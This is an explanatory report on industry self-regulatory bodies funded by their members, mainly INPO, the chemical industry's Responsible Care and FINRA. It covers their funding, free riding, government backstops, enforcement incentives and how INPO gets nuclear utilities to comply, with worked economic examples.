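# Industry self-regulatory bodies funded by their largest members

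## What is an industry self-regulatory body?

An industry self-regulatory body is a private organisation, funded by the firms in an industry, that sets rules for those firms and checks whether they follow them. Members usually pay a fee scaled to their size, called an assessment or dues, so the largest firms pay the most towards a body that oversees them. Three American examples have long track records: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates nuclear power stations; Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. In 2026 frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began planning a body modelled on FINRA.

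### Trade associations, standards bodies and regulators

Firms in an industry also pay for trade associations, whose main job is to argue the industry's case to legislators and the public. A trade association need not set rules for how its members run their plants. The nuclear industry has separate bodies for advocacy and self-regulation. Its trade association is the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose board consists largely of executives from companies that hold reactor licences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS members re-elected to NEI board of directors* (2020). INPO draws its directors from the same kind of company but does no public, media or legislative work to promote nuclear power. Such work could make INPO look less objective and could lead it to lose its not-for-profit status, according to a chapter it wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear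 Safety* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

Responsible Care is a chemical industry self-regulatory programme run by a trade association, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), which is the industry's main association in the United States. The ACC's mission statement lists both advocacy and Responsible Care. According to Indian Chemical News' *ACC elects powerful new board as chemical industry braces for global competition*, the board responsible for the programme also shapes the association's lobbying priorities and approves its budgets. Although Responsible Care is strictly a programme within an association, it counts as a self-regulatory body here because it has rules and a way of checking compliance.

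A standards body writes specifications that anyone may adopt. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 14001, which specifies how a firm should manage its environmental effects. ISO does not inspect firms that adopt the specification or penalise firms that ignore it. A self-regulatory body can make such a specification binding on its members. Members of the American Chemistry Council must certify their management systems, according to the council's *Responsible Care*, and one of the two certificates they can choose, RC14001, builds on ISO 14001.

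A government regulator gets its powers from a statute and can penalise firms that never agreed to its rules. Whether a body is self-regulatory depends more on who appoints its leaders and who gave them their authority than on who funds it. For example, Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, but the commission is not considered self-regulatory.

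FINRA is hard to classify. *CARDS Check*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, places it between a trade association and the industry's government regulator, while *Reforming FINRA*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls it neither a true self-regulatory organisation nor a government agency. American securities law calls this kind of hybrid a self-regulatory organization (SRO), meaning a private body that registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, and works under its supervision. INPO and Responsible Care are not SROs in this legal sense.

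### The three bodies

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered serious fuel damage that year. The presidential commission that investigated the accident helped persuade the industry to do so. INPO evaluates how companies run commercial nuclear plants, against standards that often go beyond federal rules. No law requires companies to join, but every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has maintained continuous membership. INPO now has 22 members.

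Responsible Care began as a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979 (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). The association began requiring members to commit to the statement in 1984, the year a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its American counterpart, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted the programme in 1988. The programme covers members' environmental, health, safety and security performance. Chemical companies do not have to join the ACC, but the *ACC Regular Member Application* requires those that apply to return a signed copy of the programme's principles with the form.

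FINRA rests on a statute, the Maloney Act of 1938, which extended self-regulation from the stock exchanges to the brokers and dealers who traded outside them. In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets, Securities, and Investment*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook (2017), quoted the reasoning of the time, that direct regulation by the SEC alone would have required a much larger agency and a large increase in public spending. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered under the act, and on 30 July 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Membership is compulsory for any firm that sells securities to the public.

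| | INPO | Responsible Care (ACC) | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year founded | 1979 | 1988 in the US; Canadian original 1984 | 2007; predecessor under a 1938 law |
| Members | 22 nuclear companies | About 160 companies in 2019 | About 3,200 securities firms |
| Legal basis | Private agreement | Condition of joining the ACC | Federal statute; SEC registration |
| Source of money | Dues by plant sites and units | ACC dues, historically by chemical sales | Mostly fees by revenue, trading and staff |
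| Board | Members' chief executives, INPO's own | Executives of member companies | 11 public, 10 industry, FINRA's chief executive |
| Strongest sanction | Suspension of membership | Loss of ACC membership | Expulsion, which closes the brokerage |
| What it publishes | General standards; no plant evaluations | Company data, unverified by the ACC | Accounts, budget, enforcement totals |

### How far the largest members really pay

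All three bodies charge large firms more than small ones, but this doesn't guarantee that a few firms provide most of the funding. That depends on how concentrated the industry is and how much of the body's money comes from other sources.

Of these bodies, INPO comes closest to being literally "funded by its largest members." Its operating budget is about $110 million, mostly from dues, which rise with the number of sites and reactor units a member runs, so owners of larger fleets pay larger shares. Split evenly among 22 members, the budget would be about $5 million each. Members also supply staff. Employees on loan from the industry, plus a few liaison staff, make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and INPO estimates in its chapter for the NRC that companies would supply another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

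In the chemical industry, it is harder to tell how much money goes to the self-regulatory programme, because members' dues support the whole association, including its lobbying. Paddock (2022), in *Executive Compensation at the American Chemistry Council (2019)*, reports that the ACC raised $130 million in 2019. Dues made up $90 million of this, or roughly $560,000 for each of the 160 members she counts. An internal paper of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the ACC's predecessor, shows that the association based dues on chemical sales and that members disagreed about which sales to count. Some may have been paying on pharmaceuticals and others not. The companies with the largest chemical sales paid the most, though each company's sales total depended partly on how it interpreted the rule.

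Whether FINRA counts as funded by its largest members is a matter of degree. In its budget summary for the year, FINRA (2026) expects operating revenue of $1,623 million. About two-thirds of that, $1,089 million, comes from regulatory fees that rise with a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. Most of the rest comes from charges for particular services, such as registrations and qualifying examinations, and about 7 per cent comes from exchanges and other regulators that hire FINRA to do work for them. The regulatory fees average about $340,000 a firm, but a national bank's securities arm pays far more than a two-person brokerage. The rate of the annual charge on staff falls as headcount rises, so a large firm pays more in total but less per person.

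### Free riding, backstops and capture

Firms fund a self-regulatory body partly because they are buying a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can be excluded from once it exists and that one person's use does not reduce for others. Street lighting is the usual example, and public confidence in an industry works in a similar way. Moffet and colleagues recount that when Dow Canada surveyed opinion around its plants in the early 1980s, people who lived within six kilometres had views about Dow in particular. People further away judged Dow by what they thought of chemical companies in general, and Dow's own good conduct made practically no difference.

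A reputation commons is a good name that a whole industry shares. It differs from street lighting in that a single firm can ruin it for everybody by having an accident. INPO says its members support it for much the same reason, because the actions of any one nuclear utility affect all the others.

Shared benefits encourage free riding, in which a firm benefits from oversight that others pay for or a good reputation that others earn. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes that trade associations impose on their members, notes that a firm can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining it. She explains that associations impose codes anyway only when citizens and government see their industry as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

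Canada's chemical producers had a problem with free riders. Their association raised its dues significantly soon after it introduced Responsible Care. Many small specialty manufacturers stayed out of the association, as did hundreds of companies that blend chemicals to make products such as carpets. These firms could benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for it, and they could also damage it. The association's president complained that if a paint company did something wrong, the next day's headlines would make every chemical producer look bad. The US Congress solved this problem for stockbroking by making membership in a self-regulatory body a condition of doing business.

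A government backstop is a public regulator that can step in, or impose harsher rules, if the private body fails. FINRA has a permanent backstop in the SEC, which, according to Cook, approves or rejects FINRA's proposed rules, can add to or delete existing ones, hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions and inspects its programmes. The nuclear industry's backstop, the NRC, operates alongside INPO and inspects the same plants for compliance with federal law, whatever INPO concludes about them. If INPO learns of a violation that the utility has not reported, INPO is responsible for making sure the NRC is told. For the Canadian chemical producers, the backstop was mostly the prospect of regulation. They hoped voluntary action would prevent restrictive regulation when the government was already reviewing its law on environmental contaminants. Such a backstop weakens if the threat of legislation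 fades.

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The term is awkward for a self-regulatory body because member firms sit on its board by design from the start, whereas a public agency is captured over years. The U.S. Code even requires an association like FINRA to give its members fair representation in choosing its directors. Members' presence on the board therefore proves little about capture. A more useful test is whether the body's staff can investigate and punish a company whose executive sits on the board or whose dues the body depends on.

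### Effectiveness and independence

That test concerns independence, which is a body's ability to act against the firms that fund it. Effectiveness is a separate property, which a body has if its members behave better than they would without it. A body run entirely by its members might still improve their conduct if they all fear the same accident, while a body with a board of outsiders might be free to punish any member and still detect very little misconduct.

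The two also need different evidence. Showing effectiveness requires knowing what would have happened anyway, which is usually the hard part. Canadian producers cut their total emissions (excluding carbon dioxide) by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues do not credit the whole fall to Responsible Care, because compulsory government reporting, a separate government-sponsored programme and legal limits on some substances were also pushing emissions down.

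The first evidence of a body's independence is who controls its appointments and money. Richard Ketchum, then head of FINRA, argued in a 2010 interview that a body with compulsory membership needs substantial representation of its members, but also a board majority that has no reason to fear being voted out by them (SEC Historical Society, *The Institution of Experience*). FINRA's board formally has such a majority, because 11 of its 22 seats belong to public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage or a self-regulatory organization, and a twelfth belongs to FINRA's own chief executive. Independence from members does not by itself make a body accountable to the public, however. Hester Peirce, a critic who later became an SEC commissioner, worried that FINRA answers to too few people outside itself.

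INPO has less formal independence. The chief executives on its board run the companies it evaluates, and its council of 10 to 15 outsiders can only advise. It also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, on the grounds that utility staff will speak frankly about their mistakes only if the information stays private. Confidentiality may plausibly make the evaluations more effective, but it weakens INPO's independence, or at least anyone's ability to confirm it, because outsiders cannot see whether evaluators are more lenient with the companies that pay the most.

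Published sanctions are limited evidence of how strictly a self-regulatory body polices its members. In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm out of about 3,200, suspended four, and barred 187 individuals from the industry. Those figures are about equally consistent with a membership that mostly behaves well and with a timid regulator. Telling the two apart would require some measure of the misconduct that FINRA missed.

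## When is it worth a large firm's while to pay for oversight of its whole industry?

A firm that pays for oversight of its whole industry shares the benefit of its spending with its competitors. The larger its share of the benefit, the more likely it is to gain by paying. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes, and its own contribution changes the result too little to repay the cost.

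Olson thought a group could overcome the free-rider problem if one member had such a large share of the benefit that it would gain even if it paid the whole cost. Other groups need compulsion or what he called a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes.

A member that pays alone will still pay for too little oversight, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else when it decides how much to spend. Smaller members benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", a phrase he also used in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008).

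### A worked example

Suppose that an industry spends q million dollars a year on oversight and that this is worth 60√q million dollars to all its firms together. The square root means that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, as it would if inspectors started with the most dangerous plants. An extra dollar of spending brings 30/√q dollars of benefit, so the firms should keep spending until 30/√q falls to 1. That happens at q = 900, where the oversight is worth $1,800 million, $900 million more than it costs.

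Now suppose one firm gets 40 per cent of the benefit and pays alone. Its gain is 24√q − q. An extra dollar brings it 12/√q dollars, so it stops at q = 144, where that return falls to $1. One more dollar would still be worth $2.50 to the industry, but the firm would receive only $1 of that. No smaller firm will add anything either. A firm with 30 per cent of the benefit, for example, would get back only 75 cents for each dollar it added.

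The largest firm's spending is proportional to the square of its share of the benefit. It would spend 36 with a 20 per cent share and 9 with a 10 per cent share. Concentrated industries should therefore find it much easier to start a self-regulatory body than fragmented ones.

The firms do better if each pays in proportion to its benefit. If total spending is q, the firm with 40 per cent pays 0.4q and gains 24√q, so it wants a total of 900, which is also best for the industry as a whole. A firm with 5 per cent pays 0.05q and gains 3√q, so it also wants 900, as does every other firm.

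Each firm would still rather not pay. At q = 900, the 5 per cent firm pays $45 million and receives $90 million of benefit. If it left and the others kept paying their shares, spending would fall to $855 million and its benefit to about $87.7 million, so it would save $45 million and lose about $2 million.

Even the largest firm has reason to leave if it expects the other firms to keep paying for oversight. The others receive 60 per cent of the benefit in total, so they would spend 324 if they acted together without the largest firm.

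| Who pays | Spending ($m) | Industry's net gain ($m) | Net gain of the 40 per cent firm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, in proportion to benefit | 900 | 900 | 360 |
| The 40 per cent firm alone | 144 | 576 | 144 |
| All the others, acting together | 324 | 756 | 432 |

The 40 per cent firm prefers staying out (432) to joining (360), as would any firm with less than half of the benefit in this example. It would join only if its refusal would make the arrangement collapse, because it would then get only 144 by paying for oversight alone. Large firms may therefore sign an agreement that takes effect only if all of them sign, but refuse one that would go ahead without them.

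Fee formulas address this problem by setting how much each firm owes, and compulsion does so by stopping firms from leaving. Nobody can observe a firm's benefit directly, so formulas rely on stand-ins such as sales, revenue or the number of reactors. An inaccurate stand-in makes firms disagree about how much oversight to buy as well as who should pay. If the 40 per cent firm had to pay half the bill, it would want spending of only 576, while the other firms, paying less than their share, would want 1,296. The quarrel among American chemical companies over which sales counted towards their dues could have had this effect.

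Olson's reasoning does not rule out voluntary oversight. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found groups sharing fisheries, forests and groundwater that had limited their own use without government coercion. They succeeded where they could negotiate rules, observe one another and enforce compliance, as Barnett and King recount in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). A few dozen companies that run similar plants and trade with one another are more like Ostrom's fishing communities than Olson's large groups of strangers.

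### Why a firm might want its competitors overseen

The worked example assumes, without a stated reason, that the firms value oversight. They might value it because they share a reputation or liability for accidents, because they fear public regulation, or because the rules would burden smaller rivals more.

Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell them apart. Outsiders may also punish a whole industry because it is easier than finding the firms at fault. The US government could not establish which companies had filled many of the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Activists who cannot rank an industry's firms may choose a boycott target more or less arbitrarily, which puts every firm at risk.

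Investors also seem to expect one company's trouble to hurt its rivals. According to studies that Barnett and King cite, a drug recall by one company cut the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1 per cent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault.

Liability can make one firm's accident costly to others even when nobody confuses them with one another. After the Bhopal gas leak, insurers became reluctant to cover any operation involving chemicals, including those that posed no danger to the public. Federal law makes American reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. The National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment* points out that a nuclear catastrophe would cost more than the utility responsible could be made to pay. A utility that considered only its own possible losses would therefore spend too little on prevention,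 which gives the others a reason to watch it.

Fear of public regulation can also lead firms to pay for industry oversight. In the early 1980s the NRC was considering stricter rules on how utilities managed and staffed their plants, according to the National Academies. INPO and a second industry group were taking on much of this work. When Congress ordered action on operator training in 1982, the NRC let INPO develop the criteria and accredit the utilities' programmes, and reviewed the accreditation itself. Utilities thus kept considerable control over training. The timing fits a wish to forestall regulation, but INPO existed by 1979, so fear of these particular proposals cannot explain its founding.

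Firms that head off regulation can also avoid a lobbying fight. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, credits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett with showing that self-regulation may benefit society by preventing a costly contest for influence between an industry and its consumers.

Firms can free ride on all three of these benefits. If legislators drop a bill because an industry has improved its conduct, firms that paid nothing towards the improvement escape the bill too. Rules that burden smaller rivals are different, because they mainly benefit the large firms that paid for them.

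Suppose every member must spend $1 million a year on compliance. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million, but only 0.01 per cent for a firm with sales of $10 billion. The large firm might support such a rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

A voluntary body can't do much harm to small firms with its rules, since they can stay out. The danger grows when the state makes membership compulsory. The Reason Foundation's *Challenging Government-Sponsored Private Regulation of Competitors* calls self-regulation without coercion essentially unobjectionable, but warns of self-interested bias and anti-competitive behaviour once a government gives private firms coercive power. Compulsory membership prevents free riding, but it also makes it easier for large firms to use the rules against small ones, which critics have accused AI developers of doing too.

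It is hard to tell from a large firm's support for a rule whether the firm wants to prevent accidents or hurt its rivals. Rules that prevent accidents usually cost something to follow, so a firm with either motive would vote for the same rule.

### Chemical companies' share prices before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King tried to measure how much one chemical company's accident costs the others, and whether Responsible Care reduced that cost. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme, along with accidents that coincided with other important news about the company. They looked at the share prices of 735 firms with at least some chemical operations.

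They measured the cumulative abnormal return over the five days after each accident. To calculate it, they estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market, using about 250 days of trading before the accident. They then compared the shares' actual movement with what that relationship predicted. If the market rose by 1 per cent and a share that normally kept pace with it did not move, its abnormal return was −1 per cent.

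Companies that had accidents lost about 1 per cent of their value on average, and a further 2.6 per cent if an employee died. The harm to other companies, which Barnett and King call spillover, was smaller and changed over time. Before the Bhopal disaster in December 1984, an average accident cost other companies with a plant in the same narrow branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between then and the start of Responsible Care's codes at the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. From 1990, the loss was negligible.

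The percentage that companies lost to spillover did not clearly depend on their size, so a company ten times as large would lose about ten times as much money, which is a reason to scale fees to size. Spillover was worse when the company that had the accident was small. Barnett and King suggest that large companies may be better at calming the public. Whatever the reason, large companies had an interest in bringing small ones into the programme.

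Before the Responsible Care programme, accidents at members of the chemical industry's trade association did more harm to other companies than accidents at non-members did. The programme removed this difference, but members' shares were no better protected than non-members' when another company had an accident. A company that joined therefore made its own accidents less costly to its competitors, including those that had not joined.

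This makes Responsible Care a public good of the kind Olson described, but it doesn't explain why any company paid for it. Association members tended to be larger and more focused on chemicals than non-members, and to work in branches of the industry with more toxic emissions, so the companies with the most at stake were more likely to join. This fits Olson's prediction that large members pay for benefits that small ones share. Barnett and King also mention anecdotal reports that large chemical companies used their power as customers to make suppliers comply, which would be a selective incentive.

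The study cannot show whether Responsible Care made plants safer, because it measures how investors reacted to accidents that had already happened. Other research had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and Barnett and King think the programme may have worked through outreach and communication instead. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. If this explanation is right, companies were paying largely for reassurance, which is valuable to them whether or not it is justified. But the researchers did not measure how much any company communicated, so the explanation is a guess.

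It is also uncertain how much of the change in spillover the programme caused. The chemical industry changed in other ways around 1990. For example, companies began reporting their toxic emissions to the federal government in 1987. A comparison of periods cannot separate the effects of these changes from the programme's. Barnett and King tested whether investors were forgetting Bhopal and found no significant effect of the time since the disaster. They also controlled for conditions in each year and for the kinds of company that chose to join, and accidents at members still did less harm once the programme existed. This comparison between members and non-members is stronger evidence than the fall in spillover over time, though no statistical correction can fully remove the problem that companies which choose to join may differ from those which don't.

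The increase after Bhopal has weaker support. Only about 4 per cent of the study's 30,751 observations come from before the disaster. Each accident produces hundreds of observations, one for each company on the stock market at the time, so the pre-Bhopal figure is probably based on about four accidents. Barnett and King take no position on whether spillovers of this size led the industry to create Responsible Care. They think companies were more worried about another very large accident, which the study could not measure.

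### Why an industry body may enforce too little

An industry could solve its free-rider problem completely and still choose less oversight than the public would want. In the worked example, the best level of spending for the firms as a group is 900. If the same oversight were worth another 60√q to people outside the industry, the best level for everyone together would be 3,600.

Members can also profit from lax enforcement at their customers' expense, as DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) point out in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*. In their model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment, and only the agent knows whether it turns out well or badly. After a good result, a dishonest agent can report a bad one and keep the difference.

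The customer can keep the agent honest by offering a success fee, a share of any good result large enough that lying isn't worth the risk. The fee can be smaller if someone is likely to investigate reports of bad results and punish fraud. Members of a self-regulatory body therefore earn more per customer when the body investigates less.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign values to the model's parameters for a laboratory experiment. In their main version, the investment pays 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, so an agent who lies about a good result can gain 180. They assume that the value an agent places on money rises with its square root, which makes agents averse to risk. If p is the chance of an investigation and a cheat who is caught keeps nothing, the agent will be honest for a fee f such that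 √f = (1 − p)√180, or f = 180(1 − p)². The fee is 180 if nobody investigates, about 83 if p is 32 per cent, and about 20 if p is 67 per cent.

The body chooses to do some investigating, because customers have other uses for their money and many would stay away if fees took almost all the profit. It balances the size of the fee against the number of customers. In each pair of payoffs in the table, the members' payoff comes first and the customers' second.

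| Body investigates | Payoffs with no government | Government's best reply | Payoffs after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 10, 1 | 67 per cent | 8, 6 |
| 32 per cent | 17, 7 | 32 per cent | 10, 9 |
| 67 per cent | 11, 13 | 0 per cent | 11, 13 |

Left to itself, the body investigates 32 per cent of bad reports, which gives its members a payoff of 17. Customers would prefer 67 per cent. If a government can also investigate, it would respond by adding another 32 per cent, which would cut the success fee to about 23 and the members' payoff to 10. The members do better if the body investigates 67 per cent itself, which leaves the government no reason to add any. The fee falls slightly further, but there are more customers because they don't have to pay for government investigations, which cost four times as much as the body's in this version of the model. The threat alone nearly doubles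 the customers' payoff, from 7 to 13. When people played the two roles in the laboratory, their choices matched the predictions. This is evidence that people can follow the model's incentives, but not that real industry bodies face the same ones.

In *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization*, an earlier version of the work, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2000) found that a self-regulatory body without outside oversight also sets lower penalties than customers would choose. If agents do not mind risk, control over enforcement earns them as much as a monopoly would, even though they compete for customers. The body becomes stricter when customers have better alternatives to its members. Cheaper investigations do not necessarily help customers, because the body may respond by investigating less.

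These results depend on several assumptions. The body cares only about its members' welfare, so a board with many outsiders might behave differently. Agents start with no money, which limits the fines they can pay and stops them from competing away their profits by paying customers for business. The agents are also identical, so the model leaves out large members, who might want stricter rules than small ones, or might pay more of the bill and expect more influence in return.

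The benefit of a government threat also depends on the assumption that the government sees how strict the body is before deciding what to do. Van Koten (2018) dropped this assumption in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*. If the body can announce strict enforcement and then quietly do less, the government can't rely on the announcement. In his version of the model, the body investigates nothing and leaves all the work to the government. With the numbers in the table, members would get 8 and customers 6, so both would be worse off than if the body could prove it was strict. His experiments supported this prediction.

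Van Koten's remedy is for the government to check whether the body carries out its announced policy, and to penalise it if it does not. This is a light form of what he calls meta-regulation, or regulating the regulator. The SEC's inspections of FINRA's programmes are an example. A government that leaves an industry body alone until something goes wrong would not meet the condition, even if its threat to step in were credible.

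Customers may also lose a way to discipline agents. Without an industry body, they can punish an agent whose results look suspicious by taking their business elsewhere. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that the threat of investigation by the body can displace this punishment, making agents better off and customers worse off.

The model fits stockbroking better than nuclear power or chemicals because brokers' frauds harm their own customers. In the model, lax enforcement can raise the success fee that customers pay, but people who live near a chemical plant pay its owner no such fee. Chemical companies can still save money by complying less fully, but each also stands to lose if another has an accident. Brokers have less reason to fear one another's frauds if customers blame only the broker who cheated them.

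## How does the nuclear industry's body make utilities comply?

INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke its licence. Its most severe step is to suspend a member, and by 2007 it had never needed to, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Utilities still let INPO's teams into their plants, accept grades from them and act on their criticism. A utility that refused would have to deal with other utilities' chief executives, an insurer that reads INPO's reports, and the NRC.

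### Founding, money and board

Human error and faults in equipment and design caused the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission asked the industry to set safety standards for management and operating practice, and to have plants independently evaluated against them. It also wanted utilities to share what they learned from operating problems and to train their operators better, partly on control-room simulators.

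The utilities acted before the commission's report came out at the end of October. Industry leaders formed INPO less than six months after the accident, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* by Wallace (2011), a former utility executive. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* by Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, credits one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one utility's plant could ruin the prospects of all the others.

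INPO had less authority at first than it has now. Wallace recalls that some members challenged it during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the organisation and strengthened it.

INPO's budget has grown more slowly than consumer prices, from $81.6 million in 2007 to about $110 million now. Over the same period, the number of members sharing the bill fell from 27 to 22. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and staff on loan bring the total to about 375.

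INPO's budget comes to about $1.2 million for each of the 95 or so reactors in the United States. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). If so, INPO would save utilities as much as its budget by preventing one such shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years, not counting the cost of the staff that utilities lend. This gives a utility a financial reason to follow INPO's advice even if it doesn't care about the industry's reputation.

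In 2007 INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, whom the members elected annually. At least two directors must have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. The board approves the dues each year, so the companies that pay them also decide how much INPO can spend. The board also chooses INPO's chief executive. Ellis, a retired admiral, thinks it helps if this person comes from outside the industry.

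### An evaluation, step by step

INPO evaluates each American plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews with the smaller site visits it introduced in 2021. The full reviews follow the procedures of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body that shares safety information among plants. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre.

Evaluators study the plant's operating data before the team arrives, and may visit early to watch a refuelling shutdown or another busy period. A full review team has about 18 to 25 people and usually spends about two weeks at the plant. A smaller site visit starts with a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant's performance makes that necessary.

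Some of the evaluators are peers, employees lent by other utilities for the visit. They know the work because they do it themselves, and they take ideas home to their own plants. Peers might go easy on a plant whose staff could soon be evaluating theirs, but they also have a reason to be strict, since a serious accident there would hurt their own employers. Outsiders cannot tell which motive is stronger.

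The team compares the plant with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas, including operations, maintenance, training and leadership. Members help write these standards, and Ellis likens the result to an open-book quiz. INPO makes the final decision, according to Wallace, and makes no allowance for obstacles at a particular utility, such as a labour agreement. Control-room crews must also handle simulated emergencies while the team watches.

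At the end of the visit, the team briefs the utility's chief executive in person. It describes the plant's strengths and weaknesses and often adds subjective impressions so that the utility can deal with problems before they affect performance. The chief executive also learns the plant's grade.

INPO prepared a set of indicators on every plant for a meeting of chief executives in 1983. One indicator was an overall assessment, which later became a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced. Plants with a 3 or 4 may have widespread equipment problems, leaders who set low standards, or staff who lack basic knowledge. By 2007, no plant had received a 5 in more than a decade.

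After the visit, the utility commits in writing to specific improvements, and later teams check whether they worked. Between visits, an INPO employee responsible for about six plants follows their data and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO gives weak plants more attention than good ones. It can place the weakest in a category called Special Focus and require them to take recovery measures.

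### Pressure from other chief executives

INPO gives each plant's grade to its chief executive in private, but the chief executives also see one another's grades. Rees describes an annual conference at which INPO's president showed them the latest grades for each utility by name. The executive at the bottom of the list had to sit among colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant would damage their companies too. Wallace reports 100 per cent attendance at the conference.

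If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board of directors. The board can replace the chief executive, and Wallace lists changes of leadership among the results. INPO can also require a utility's executives to appear before INPO's own board, where they face the heads of other utilities. Ellis says INPO's directors criticise their peers and help deliver unwelcome messages, even to their own staff.

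This pressure has sometimes stopped a plant from running. In INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they resolved specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. This is INPO's own account, which Ellis and his predecessor Zack Pate gave to a government commission in 2010. It does not identify the companies or the other pressures on them to act.

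### The link to insurance

Most American utilities with reactors insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures. These utilities have instructed INPO to let NEIL see their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. According to INPO's chapter for the NRC, evaluation results affect members' insurance rates. Wallace adds that a poor grade can affect how much coverage a utility gets.

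INPO does not say how much a poor grade adds to a premium, so the size of this incentive is unknown. If the amount is small compared with the cost of repairs, a utility might just pay it. The threat to withdraw cover altogether is more serious. NRC rules require each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage to the site itself, and INPO warned in 2007 that a suspended member would find it harder to get insurance. A utility without this cover would be breaking a federal rule, so a utility that left INPO could lose the right to run its plant, even though no law requires membership.

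Utilities also share the cost of harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for nuclear accidents, and its main provisions now run until 2065. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors pay towards the rest. Their payment is called a retrospective premium because they owe it only after an accident.

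| Source of compensation | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent, if a court finds it necessary | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
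| Total, which is also the limit on liability | | About $16.3 billion |

On paper, this arrangement makes utilities insure one another. Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of harm to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $2.5 billion, at about $26 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would pay about $526 million for an accident at another company's plant. If the company at fault owned only one reactor, it would pay about $26 million, or about 1 per cent of the shared cost.

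The shared premium is a weak explanation of why utilities support INPO. Congress created the premium in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, and the utilities did not set up a body like INPO in response. The maximum was then only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it substantially until 1988. No accident has yet triggered the payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, far less than the $500 million that insurance would cover today. The premium also doesn't depend on a plant's grade, so a utility can't lower its premium by improving its own plant.

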